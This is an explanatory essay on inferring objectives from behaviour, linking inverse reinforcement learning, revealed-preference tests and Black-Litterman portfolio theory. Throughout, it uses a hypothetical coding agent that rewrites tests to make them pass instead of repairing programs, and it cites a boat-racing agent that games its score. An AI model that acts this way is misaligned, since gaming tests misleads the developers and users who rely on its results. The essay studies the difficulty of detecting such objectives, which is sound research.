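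The argument is most worrying for a machine that tries to help people by inferring what they want. If it adopts the minimiser's reward as its goal, it will work against them. Someone who only wants to predict an AI system can ignore the difference between the maximiser and the minimiser, because they always behave the same way. The third pair still matters for prediction. While the test file is read-only, an agent that repairs programs out of habit behaves just like one that wants tests to pass, but the two may behave differently once the file is editable.

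### Assumptions about the planner

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation could establish. An earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann's *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), gives the example of a spelling contestant who is asked to spell "normative", says "N, O, A", swears, and turns red. Nearly everyone would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. They assume that embarrassment is a sign of failing at something one wanted to do, and people mostly agree on such assumptions because they have similar ideas about how humans work.

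It is much less clear what should count as embarrassment in an AI system, since a language model may apologise for an error because its training rewarded apologies. A model's comments on its own conduct can be poor evidence of its aims, as with Mythos 5's arguments that its target was simulated.

Another approach is to assume that people plan in one of a few specified ways. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers people who may have false beliefs, choose somewhat randomly, or discount hyperbolically. A "naive" discounter does not foresee giving in to temptation, and a "sophisticated" one does. Suppose a café meal is worth 10 to somebody and a doughnut is worth 6, and they divide the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. The café is five steps away, and the doughnut shop is three steps along the route. At the start, the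 café is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the doughnut 6/4, or 1.5, so a naive discounter sets out for the café. At the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 10/3, or 3.33, so they stop there.

In one test, the person chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. Most IRL methods would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnut trips. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar journeys, and the highest-rated explanations involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

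Steinhardt and Evans show how much the inferred preferences depend on which kinds of error the model allows for. They simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for random error assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned this a high probability.

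Armstrong and Mindermann point out that Evans and colleagues get sensible answers because their list has only six planners, none of which tries to do badly. This is accurate but a weak objection, since some assumption is unavoidable and few people try to fail. A more practical difficulty is that the list may leave out the bias that matters. Psychologists have catalogued human biases for decades, but an observer of an AI system has much less evidence to draw on.

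Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated agents moving around small mazes with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One agent was optimal. Five had systematic biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. Six more were noisy versions of these. They trained a neural network to imitate how an agent plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner could collect using it.

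| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then adjust it to the data | 85–86% |
| Learn the planner and rewards with no starting point | −4% to 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's argument, since the method learned nothing useful about rewards without some reason to think the agent competent. Yet one version of it predicted an optimal agent's moves in new mazes with 72% accuracy, against 64% for the next best method. That version also scored 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that the network had learned to copy the behaviour without using the reward. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an observer has found the right objective. Steinhardt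 and Evans give a similar example, in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, and the mistaken theory that they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions.

Learning the bias helped, but the neural network was an imperfect planner, and its planning errors outweighed the gain. An exact planning algorithm that treated every agent as optimal scored 98% on an optimal agent, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. It also beat them on all five agents that were biased but not noisy. It failed on noisy agents, scoring only 9% on the Boltzmann-rational one. Shah and colleagues think the optimality assumption did well on agents without noise because most of them eventually reached the best square, and knowing where that square is gets most of the reward. Biases would probably cause larger errors in tasks where the agent's destination doesn't reveal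 its objective.

Bias can even help an observer infer what someone wants. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper on reward inference, describes someone who must choose whether to approach a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward they prefer, so the observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward. As with the noisy agents, though, the observer has to know about the optimism to interpret the choice correctly.

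### Checking choices against each other

Comparing several choices can reveal mistakes that can't be seen in a single choice. In the two-market example, the investor's holdings imply a German return of 9.5% before the correlation changes. If the investor then moves to the best portfolio, the new holdings imply 9.0%. The two figures cannot both be right unless the investor's forecast changed between the two choices. That is usually possible with investors, but researchers can reset an AI system and give it both problems in the same state.

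This test assumes the mean-variance objective. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem makes it possible to test whether choices fit any objective in which more is better. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using it to evaluate language models. Suppose the coding agent has 10 credits to spend on test runs and code reviews. On Monday, a test run costs 1 credit and a review costs 2, and the agent buys two runs and four reviews. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and it buys four runs and two reviews.

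On each day, the agent could have bought the other day's purchases for 8 credits and still added something extra. It therefore seems to prefer Monday's purchases on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. Indifference between the two doesn't explain these choices, because the other day's purchases plus the extra would then have been better than what it bought. No stable objective in which more is better fits both days' choices.

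The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to chains of choices. An agent reveals a preference for A over B if it chose A when it could have afforded B. If a chain of such preferences leads from A to B, then A must have cost at least as much as B when the agent chose B. Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when a single continuous, concave utility function that increases with every good can explain all of them. The function must increase with every good because otherwise indifference to everything could explain any set of choices.

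The critical cost efficiency index measures how close choices are to being consistent. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by the same fraction when deciding what the agent could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction that produces no contradiction. In the example, the rejected purchases cost 8 of the 10 credits, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, the agent behaves like one with consistent preferences that wastes up to 20% of its budget. An index of 1 means the choices are consistent, apart from some cases where two options cost exactly the same. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random avoids these cases.

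With few budgets, an agent can easily pass by luck. One that divided its credits at random on Monday and Tuesday would satisfy GARP 89% of the time. More budgets make a lucky pass less likely, but an agent without anything we would call a goal can still pass. A simple script that always spends half its credits on each item will pass however many budgets it faces, because its purchases happen to maximise the number of runs multiplied by the number of reviews.

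Passing GARP also doesn't identify the objective, since many utility functions can fit the same choices. A minimiser of −R passes whenever a maximiser of R does. An investor whose attachment to German shares leads to the same kind of overweight at every set of prices also passes. GARP can show that choices are optimal for some objective, but not that the agent wants that objective or that its developers would approve of it. Andrews makes the last point, that coherent behaviour can serve a terrible objective.

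Andrews also describes a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that covers beliefs and preferences together. The agent divides money among claims that each pay out in one possible outcome, at varying prices. Its choices pass if one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money can explain them all. An agent fails, for instance, if it buys more of the claim that pays when a repair succeeds, and less of the claim that pays when the repair fails, after the first becomes relatively more expensive. The basic test assumes money is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. Without that assumption, a large bet on success could mean either that the agent expects success or that it has more use for money when the repair succeeds.

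### Checking the market against past returns

The market portfolio is harder to test by repetition because beliefs and prices change together, so economists compare it with past returns instead. Roll (1977) argued in *Critique of asset pricing theory tests* that the only testable hypothesis of models such as the CAPM is that the market portfolio is mean-variance efficient, meaning that no other portfolio offers a higher expected return for the same variance. Researchers using historical averages and volatilities typically found that stand-ins for the market portfolio were far from efficient.

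Levy and Roll (2010), in *The Market Portfolio May Be Mean/Variance Efficient After All*, required the portfolio to be efficient, much as in reverse optimisation. They kept the historical correlations fixed and looked for the smallest changes to the average returns and volatilities that would make it so. Their portfolio consisted of the hundred largest American shares at the end of 2006, weighted by market value, and they used ten years of monthly returns.

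The 200 adjusted figures did not differ statistically significantly from their historical values, either individually or as a set. For example, the adjustment lowered one share's average return from 3.9% to 2.2% a month. That is a very large change to a forecast, but the share's volatility was 15% a month, so an average taken over ten years has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a change of 1.7 points is unremarkable.

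Levy and Roll's result removes an objection to the optimality assumption but gives little reason to believe the assumption is true. Data too noisy to reject one set of expected returns are usually too noisy to reject many others, including sets under which the market portfolio is inefficient. For Black and Litterman's purposes, it is still reassuring that returns consistent with the market weights can lie so close to the historical record.

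In 2010, Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo showed that such returns are rare. With many assets and a randomly drawn covariance matrix, every efficient portfolio almost always includes at least one short position, which the market portfolio never does. Hedge Fund Alpha describes the exchange that followed. Levy and Roll replied in 2015 that slight price changes, as the market approaches equilibrium, are enough to make such a case fit the CAPM. Brennan and Lo answered that the cases that fit are isolated as well as rare, and become more remote as the number of assets grows. Levy and Roll's defence relies on trading to push the market portfolio towards optimality.

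### Training as a reason to assume optimality

Training also pushes an AI system's behaviour towards an optimum, although no market sets a price on its actions. Developers score what the system does and repeatedly adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After enough training, the system should score well in situations like those it trained on. Developers can check this directly because they know the scoring rule and can compare the system's score with the best anyone has achieved.

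This is a reason to think the behaviour is nearly optimal for the training signal, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Mindermann and Armstrong mention an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course because it had found a way to earn a high score by crashing round in circles. Its behaviour makes sense if it was optimising the score, but an observer who assumed it was trying to win the race would have thought it incompetent.

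The training signal may also differ from the objective the system acquires. Suppose the coding agent could edit the test file in 2% of its training tasks, and the signal was 1 whenever the test passed. Repairs work 80% of the time. An agent whose objective is working programs always repairs the program and scores 80%. An agent whose objective is passing tests rewrites the test when it can, repairs the program otherwise, and scores 80.4%. The first agent gets more than 99% of the best possible score, so training might never remove the small remaining gap. The difference between the agents would become obvious if a customer let them edit every file, because the second would then rewrite the test every time.

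The approach that did best in Shah and colleagues' experiment does not solve this problem, because it learned each agent's planner from tasks in which the researchers knew the agent's reward. Developers of a trained AI system know its training signal but not its reward. If they treat the signal as the reward, they assume what they are trying to infer.

Sometimes the system is still learning while the observer watches it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption of optimality with weaker ones. One is that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero over time. Another is that its behaviour gradually approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy. They prove that some methods can infer the reward under such assumptions and that in other cases no guarantee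 is possible. Early mistakes do less harm to the inference because the observer expects them. But the shortfall is measured against the reward the learner is actually pursuing, so the observer must still assume that training has made the system good at pursuing its own objective as well as at raising its score.

Markets and training also differ in how long they keep correcting mistakes. An investor who misprices a share today can still lose money on it tomorrow, even if conditions have changed. Training corrects only the mistakes that occur during training, and developers often stop adjusting a system before they release it. The case for assuming optimality is therefore weakest in new situations, where an observer most needs to know the objective.

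## Inferring objectives when the shortfall is bounded

An observer who doubts that an agent chose optimally can assume instead that its choice fell short of the best one by at most ε. The observer then keeps every objective under which the shortfall is within that limit. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "suboptimality loss" for the shortfall under a candidate objective. Reverse optimisation requires this loss to be zero. If it can be as large as ε, there is a range of answers, and the width of the range depends on the shape of the objective.

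### A margin of error for implied returns

Suppose an investor expects returns μ, so that their best portfolio is w* = (1/δ)Σ⁻¹μ, but they hold w. The objective has no slope at w*, so a departure from it costs only what the curvature of the risk penalty takes away:

loss = (δ/2)(w − w*)′Σ(w − w*).

The analyst sees w and calculates Π = δΣw, which means that w − w* equals (1/δ)Σ⁻¹(Π − μ). Substituting this and requiring the loss to be at most ε gives

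**(μ − Π)′Σ⁻¹(μ − Π) ≤ 2δε.**

With one risky asset, this condition reduces to (μ − Π)²/σ² ≤ 2δε. With two assets, the admissible returns fill an ellipse centred on Π, and with more they fill an ellipsoid. The range for any single asset is its value in Π plus or minus σ√(2δε), where σ is the asset's volatility.

If the shortfall on the seven-country portfolio is at most 0.1% a year, or €100 on €100,000, and δ = 2.5, the square root is 0.071. Each expected return can then differ from its implied value by up to 7.1% of that country's market volatility. The American implied return of 7.6% becomes a range of about 6.3% to 8.9%, and the German one of 9.0% becomes 7.1% to 10.9%.

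These ranges are wide for such a small loss, and tightening the bound narrows them slowly. If the investor loses at most a hundredth of a percentage point a year, which is €10 on the same portfolio, the American range is still 7.2% to 8.0%. The objective is nearly flat around its peak, so an investor can hold a portfolio some distance from the best one and lose almost nothing.

The returns can't vary independently within their ranges. French and German shares move closely together, so if the German return is at the top of its range, the French one must be 9.9%, well above its implied value of 8.4%. The range for the difference between two returns depends on the volatility of holding one asset against the other, which is 13.9% for this pair. Germany's implied lead over France is 0.6 points, and the bound allows anything from −0.4 to 1.6. An analyst who allows for a loss of €100 therefore can't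 say which of the two markets the investor expects to do better. (Black and Litterman describe their own uncertainty about expected returns with a bell-shaped distribution around Π whose covariance is τΣ, with τ a small number, and its contours are ellipsoids of exactly this shape.)

The ellipsoid also gives a range for predictions. In the earlier two-market example, an investor's 5-point mistake led the analyst to predict an American weight of 29%, instead of 70%, after the correlation rose to 0.95. That mistake cost the investor only 0.013% a year. If the analyst had used this figure as the bound, the predicted weight would have ranged from −17% to 75%, which includes the correct 70%. With a bound of 0.1%, the range is −97% to 155%, which is too wide to be useful.

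Observing the investor again under the new correlation would help narrow the possible objectives. *Deciding When to Decide*, a 2026 paper on decisions under changing conditions, points out that when the same objective drives decisions in several environments, it must fit all of them, so each new environment can narrow the set of possible objectives but not widen it. A loss of up to 0.1% leaves Germany's lead over America uncertain by 1.5 points either way at the old correlation, but by only 0.8 points at a correlation of 0.95. The uncertainty is smaller because a wrong belief about which of two close substitutes is better leads to a large bet and is therefore expensive.

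### Agents that slip occasionally

When an agent faces many situations, a single slip can break the assumption that it acts perfectly optimally. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) includes a proof that uses a simple example. An agent meets 1,000 equally likely situations and chooses between the same two actions, A and B, in each. The observer knows that A is worth θ more than B in every situation, for some unknown θ between −1 and 1. If the agent always chooses A, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it chooses B in one situation and A in the rest, its behaviour is optimal only when θ is exactly 0, so the observer has to conclude that the agent is indifferent between A and B. If the observer instead allows an average loss of up to 0.001 per situation, every θ from 0 to 1 is possible again.

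With a bound on the loss, the feasible reward set contains every reward function R for which

(value of the best policy under R) − (value of the agent's policy under R) ≤ ε.

Each alternative policy contributes one inequality that is linear in R. The coding agent that always repairs the program gets 0.58 from repair and could get 0.9T from rewriting the test, where T is its reward for a false pass. Raising ε from zero to 0.1 raises the upper limit on T from 0.65 to 0.76. This increase is proportional to ε, whereas the range of implied returns grows with the square root of ε and so widens quickly even when ε is small. However, the set of rewards consistent with the agent's policy was already wide when ε was zero.

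The bound also depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward halves the loss, so any reward function will satisfy the bound if it is scaled down enough. The investor's loss can be measured in percentage returns, but an agent's rewards have no natural unit, so the observer has to fix their scale before a bound of 0.1 means anything.

Lazzati and colleagues propose reporting how much the observed choice loses under each candidate reward, because a yes-or-no test of optimality treats small and large losses alike. In their example, someone eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One candidate reward assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the cake, while another assigns 0 to the muffin and 1 to the cake. Both rewards fail the test, but choosing the muffin loses only 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second.

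They also prove that estimating the whole feasible set can require at least one observation of the agent in every state, even in environments with a simple linear structure. That is impossible for a language model, whose states include every conversation it might have. Checking one candidate reward at a time can take far less data, because an unseen mistake in a rare state hardly changes the loss. The check may therefore miss an agent that behaves terribly in one rare state, unless the candidate reward penalises that behaviour very heavily.

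### Combining imperfect demonstrators

Several agents with the same objective can reveal more about it than one, even when some of them choose badly. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and the team's test drivers. The observer knows an upper limit on how far each weaker expert falls short of the optimal one.

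The weaker experts limit how bad the optimal expert's rejected options can be. Suppose one coding agent is optimal and always repairs the program, so T is below 0.65. Another agent has the same objective but always rewrites the test, and the observer knows that it loses at most 0.1 by doing so. Then 0.9T can't be more than 0.1 below 0.58, so T must be above 0.54. Together, the two agents' choices put T between 0.54 and 0.65.

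An additional expert is useful only if it takes some action that the optimal expert never takes, because the constraint applies only to such actions. Poiani and colleagues point out that a weaker expert adds nothing if it behaves identically to the optimal one, or if the declared limit on its shortfall is as large as the biggest possible loss.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume an optimal expert. They set a separate bound on each demonstrator's shortfall and keep the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 across all states and actions.

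Suppose two coding agents share an objective and each chooses once among repairing the program, rewriting the test and asking for help. The first repairs or rewrites, each with probability 0.5. The second repairs or asks, each with probability 0.5. The observer allows each agent an expected loss of up to 0.5. If only repairing earned a reward of 1, each agent would lose exactly 0.5, so that objective is admissible. If only rewriting earned the reward, the second agent would lose 1, which rules that objective out. The first agent's behaviour likewise rules out a reward for asking alone. Neither agent behaves well, but they fail in different ways, so each agent's behaviour rules out an objective that the other's would allow.

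Observing the two agents does not determine the reward. A reward of 0.5 each for rewriting and asking, with nothing for repairing, stays in the set because each agent would lose only 0.25 under it. Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator narrows the set exactly when that demonstrator would lose more than its bound under some reward still in the set.

They also give two conditions under which the remaining rewards must rate the truly optimal behaviour highly. One is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and has a small bound. The other is that every reward that rates the optimal behaviour badly violates some demonstrator's bound, which can hold even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Their proof needs the declared bounds to be tight, meaning that each such demonstrator loses almost as much as the observer allows, because loose bounds could leave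 wrong rewards in the set.

Most other methods pool the demonstrators' choices and fit a single noisy model, so many bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one. Suppose one agent repairs the program 99% of the time, with a loss of at most 0.01, and many others always rewrite the test, with a loss of up to 1. A bound of 1 rules out no objectives, so the crowd doesn't affect the feasible set, and the good agent's bound leaves only objectives with at most a trivial preference for rewriting. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy IRL eventually infers a strong preference for rewriting as the crowd grows, even if it treats the crowd as noisier than the good agent.

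### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL on a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent has to reach one corner. Twenty squares contain portals to other squares. An optimal agent knows the right action at every portal, and a demonstrator who doesn't know a portal acts as if it weren't there. In one set of tests, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. Each demonstrator provided 100 journeys of up to 40 steps, with a declared bound of 0.1.

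The researchers scored each inferred reward by how much the truly optimal behaviour would lose under it. The table gives averages over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
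| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows show that twenty specialists, none of them close to optimal, were enough for the new method to find a reward under which the optimal behaviour is nearly the best. The additional demonstrators hardly helped the older method. Part of the gap may arise because Kim and colleagues fixed the older method's temperature at 1 for every demonstrator.

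The bounds only partly explain the result. There are 2,000 combinations of square and action, and the rewards add up to 1. Under this scoring, no behaviour can lose more than the largest single reward, so a bound of 0.1 excludes only rewards that give more than a tenth of the total to one action on one square. A constant reward always satisfies the bounds and would have zero error. To avoid such answers, the method picks the remaining reward that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a baseline policy that the observer assumes is much worse. As with Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule, the extra precision comes from an assumption, in this case about which behaviour is bad.

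The baseline matters even more in Kim and colleagues' other experiment. They wrote arithmetic questions that require a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five scripted demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to score answers, and checked how often it scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool.

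The new method averaged a win rate of 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 0.323, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With all five demonstrators, four in five tool calls in the data were "unknown", and a method that rewards common behaviour will learn to reward them. But the new method received a baseline answer in which every call was "unknown", so it had an example of bad behaviour that maximum-entropy IRL lacked.

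In this experiment, the observer used a language model to learn the objective of five scripts with known defects. The result is evidence that the method can work with a neural network, but not that it can recover a language model's own objective. To do that, an observer would need several AI systems that share an objective and fail in different ways. Models from different companies, or even successive versions of one model, may well have different objectives, and combining their bounds could then exclude every model's true reward.

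### Many samples from one agent

Researchers can easily get thousands of samples from a single AI model, which looks like a substitute for several demonstrators. Ahmadi and colleagues study the closest case in inverse optimisation, where one decision-maker, such as a patient recording their meals for months, faces the same problem repeatedly and the observer sees each decision with some noise. Their method, Pooled Inverse Optimization, assumes that all the records are noisy versions of a single best decision. In its simplest form, it averages the records, finds the nearest decision that is optimal for some objective, and returns every objective for which that decision is optimal.

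Averaging K records recovers the decision with an expected error of at most 2σ/√K, where σ is the typical size of the noise in one record. Four times as many records therefore halve this bound. In simulated problems with ten variables, the median error fell from 1.5 with ten records to 0.06 with ten thousand.

More records did not make the objective clearer, because when the objective is linear, repeated records of the same corner don't narrow the cone of possible objectives. Ahmadi and colleagues compared the direction of the objective their method returned with the true one, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The median similarity was between 0.07 and 0.23 and did not improve as the number of records grew.

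For an AI model, a precise policy is the equivalent of a precise decision. If the coding agent repairs the program in 70% of sessions, a log of 100 sessions estimates that share with a standard error of 4.6 points, and a log of 10,000 reduces the error to about half a point. But if the agent wrongly believes that the test is faulty, it will believe so in all 10,000 sessions, so the longer log will be just as misleading. The samples also count as a single demonstrator, since they all come from the same policy. To narrow the feasible reward set, researchers would do better to run the model in new environments than to repeat the old one.

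Even random errors may fail to average out. The guarantee requires noise that averages zero, and Ahmadi and colleagues show that this is impossible when the best decision is a unique corner and every recorded decision is one the agent could have made. Suppose the coding agent's best policy is to repair every program, but in 5% of sessions it slips and asks for help. It can't make up for this by repairing more than 100% of programs in other sessions, so the average repair rate settles at 95%. An observer who treats that average as optimal must conclude that the agent is indifferent between repairing and asking.

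A bound on the loss handles this case better. If asking is worth g less than repairing, the agent loses 0.05g on average through its slips, so a bound of ε = 0.01 allows g to be as large as 0.2. The observer no longer has to infer that the agent is indifferent, though it may be.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues distinguish errors in the record from errors by the agent, because an observer should filter out recording errors but predict the agent's own. When an AI model appears to slip, the error is usually the model's own. If the coding agent deletes a project in one session in a thousand, averaging out the deletions would remove the behaviour its developers most need to predict.

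### Choosing ε

The bound has to come from outside the observed behaviour. A single policy is always consistent with a shortfall bound of ε = 0, so any declared bound is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense.

If the analyst sets ε too low, the inferred set excludes the true objective. The investor who expects both the American and German markets to beat cash by 7%, but holds only American shares, has a shortfall of 0.18% a year. With ε at 0.1%, the analyst infers that the investor expects American shares to beat cash by between 7.4% and 10.1%, which excludes the true 7%. Setting ε at 0.2% widens the range to include it. The analyst could not have told from the holdings that 0.1% was too low.

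Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest estimating ε from several choices by finding the smallest value for which some objective explains them all. They say this works only if the records contain no noise and the true objective is among the candidates. Even then, the estimate can be too low, because the search picks the objective under which the choices look best, and they may look worse under the true one. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that suboptimal actions have a positive suboptimality loss even at the true objective. For the investor who held too much in German shares before the correlation changed and the best portfolio afterwards, the smallest workable ε is 0.006%, less than half of the 0.013% that the mistake cost.

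Kim and colleagues recommend starting with a generous bound and tightening it while checking how well the inferred reward performs on new data. This is sensible for training a machine to do a task, because the developers can see whether it does the task well. It is less useful for inferring an AI system's objective, since there may be no independent measure of success. The system's training score can't serve as that measure, because ε refers to the shortfall on the system's own objective, which may differ from the one used in training.

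A lower limit on the loss would exclude the constant reward, under which no behaviour loses anything. Lazzati and colleagues let the observer specify that the agent loses at least L and at most U, and any L above zero is enough to exclude it. But the observer then has to know that the agent made a mistake by its own standards, which is at least as hard to establish as an upper limit.

Economists who study advertising auctions avoid committing to one bound on the shortfall. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) treats an advertiser's value for a click and its regret, the average shortfall against the best fixed bid, as two unknowns, and finds every pair that fits the bids. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) takes the same approach because an analyst who believes that a bidder's regret is low usually doesn't know how low. Suppose that, compared with an advertiser's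 actual bids, a fixed high bid would have brought 10 more clicks a day and cost €15 more, and a fixed low bid would have brought 10 fewer and cost €25 less. Whatever a click is worth to the advertiser, at least one of these fixed bids would have done better than the actual bids. The smallest regret that fits is €5 a day, with a value of €2 per click, and a regret of €10 a day allows values from €1.50 to €2.50.

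The developers of the coding agent could make a similar list. If the agent always repairs programs, a T of 0.65 or less implies no loss, a T of 0.76 implies a loss of 0.1, and a T of 1 implies a loss of 0.32. An agent that valued a false pass as highly as a working program would therefore give up about a third of the reward it could get by rewriting the test. The developers may find it easier to judge whether an agent this capable would make such a large and simple mistake than to choose ε in advance. They would still have to make sure the agent knew it could edit the test file.

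## Combining implied objectives with other evidence

Developers who ask whether a capable agent would give up a third of its reward are using evidence from outside the observed behaviour. Black and Litterman treated implied returns only as a starting point and gave investors a formula for adding such evidence to them.

### Correcting the implied returns

The model's prior for the true expected returns, μ, is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on Π, with covariance matrix τΣ. It represents what the investor believes before adding any personal opinions. Some analysts set τ to one divided by the number of periods in the data. With fifty years of annual data, τ is 0.02. The prior for the American market is then centred on 7.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.7% × √0.02, or 2.6 percentage points.

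The investor's views are estimates of the returns on particular portfolios. The model writes them as Pμ = Q, give or take an error. Each row of P contains the weights of one portfolio, Q contains the investor's estimates, and Ω is the covariance matrix of the errors, so larger variances in Ω mean less confidence. Combining the prior with the views gives a new distribution, the posterior, whose mean is

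**μ̄ = [(τΣ)⁻¹ + P′Ω⁻¹P]⁻¹ [(τΣ)⁻¹Π + P′Ω⁻¹Q].**

With one asset, the posterior mean is an average of the two estimates, each weighted by one divided by its variance. Suppose an investor thinks American shares will beat cash by 5% and is as unsure of this as of the implied 7.6%. The posterior mean is then halfway between them, at 6.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. If the investor's view had half the standard deviation, it would count four times as much as the prior and the posterior mean would be 5.5%.

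The formula also fixes the problem He and Litterman met when they edited the implied returns by hand to favour Germany, which changed the weights of four countries the investor had no opinion about. Suppose the investor expects German shares to beat a mix of French and British ones by 5%, while Π implies a lead of 1.8 points. If the investor is equally unsure of both figures, the posterior lead is their average, 3.4 points. The investor then puts an extra 30% of their wealth into German shares and sells French and British shares worth 9% and 21% of it. The other four weights do not change, because the formula adjusts every market's expected return according to how that market moves with the portfolio in the view. For example, America's expected return rises by half a point, which is enough to keep its weight at 61.5%.

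### The smallest joint violation

Dimitris Bertsimas and his co-authors reach the same formula without any probability distributions. In their reading, the posterior mean is the μ that minimises

(μ − Π)′(τΣ)⁻¹(μ − Π) + (Pμ − Q)′Ω⁻¹(Pμ − Q).

The first term measures how far μ is from satisfying the equilibrium condition, μ = δΣw, and the second measures how far it is from satisfying the views. In the one-asset example, 6.3% is 1.3 points from each estimate. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance, two misses of 1.3 points produce half the penalty of a single miss of 2.6.

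One example has ten industry sectors and a view of 1% where equilibrium implied about 0.39%. No set of expected returns can match both, so the formula finds a compromise. If it penalised deviations from each equally, the result would be about 0.7%.

The first term equals the shortfall from the previous section multiplied by 2δ/τ. If American shares were the only risky asset and their expected return were 6.3%, an investor whose holding implied 7.6% would be losing about 0.1% a year. A view can therefore lead the analyst to conclude that the observed holding was slightly suboptimal, and the analyst now has to choose τ and Ω instead of a bound on the shortfall.

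### Getting back the starting portfolio

Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2012), in *Deconstructing Black-Litterman*, object that the method gives investors the portfolio they already wanted. Without views, the forward formula returns whatever weights the analyst started from, so implied returns "can make any crazy portfolio" optimal. They also object to the way investors use τ. In their example, a view that American shares will beat European ones by 5% leads to short positions in France, Germany and Britain. Investors who dislike this often lower τ until the short positions disappear, which means changing a stated belief to get a more convenient answer. (Two of the three hold a patent on a competing method, which their firm licenses.)

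The objection to the starting portfolio is sound when the analyst chooses that portfolio arbitrarily, as Michaud and colleagues do in their example. They put 20% in each of two bond indices, 30% in American shares and 6% in each of five other stock markets, and these weights don't reflect any investors' beliefs. The objection is weaker for the real market portfolio, because its weights contain information about what investors expect.

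Defenders of the model say it is meant to fall back on the market portfolio, since an investor with no special knowledge has no reason to depart from it. Kolm and colleagues show that the formula is an exact application of Bayes' rule when the prior and the errors in the views are normal. It works with any normal prior, so an investor who distrusts the market can start from a different one. They accept that crashes are more common than a normal distribution implies, and that the CAPM leaves out influences on returns that most researchers now recognise.

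None of this justifies changing τ after seeing the weights. An investor can avoid the temptation by fixing τ in advance. Michaud and colleagues report that, in their example, setting τ to one divided by the number of periods gives nearly the same portfolio as tuning it.

They also tested how much the implied returns depend on the covariance matrix, by simulating other matrices that the same data could have produced. In nine simulations out of ten, the implied return on Canadian shares was between 7.4% and 11.0%, compared with the original figure of 9.2%. When they fixed the returns and solved for the weights, the weight of European bonds ranged from −126% to 102%. Inferring returns from weights is therefore more stable than calculating weights from returns, though an uncertainty of almost two percentage points either way is still considerable.

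Evidence on investment performance is favourable but provides little information about Π itself. Chen and colleagues tested the model on shares in the S&P 500 index from July 1999 to December 2010, with views taken from analysts' target prices. Each month, they ranked the shares in each of nine sectors by the return implied by the target prices. They then added a long position in the top group and a short position in the bottom group to the market portfolio. The combined portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.223, compared with 0.088 for the market, and did better in seven of eight overlapping sub-periods. In the other, 2003 to 2007, the two ratios were almost identical, at 1.324 and 1.325.

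However, they assumed that shares in the same sector had the same implied return, so they never had to calculate Π. Trusting equilibrium less, by raising τ from 0.1 to 0.5, also increased the Sharpe ratio to 0.402. The gain over the market therefore came from the analysts' rankings. The test shows that the market portfolio was a workable base for those rankings, but not whether implied returns are good forecasts.

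### Doubting the market itself

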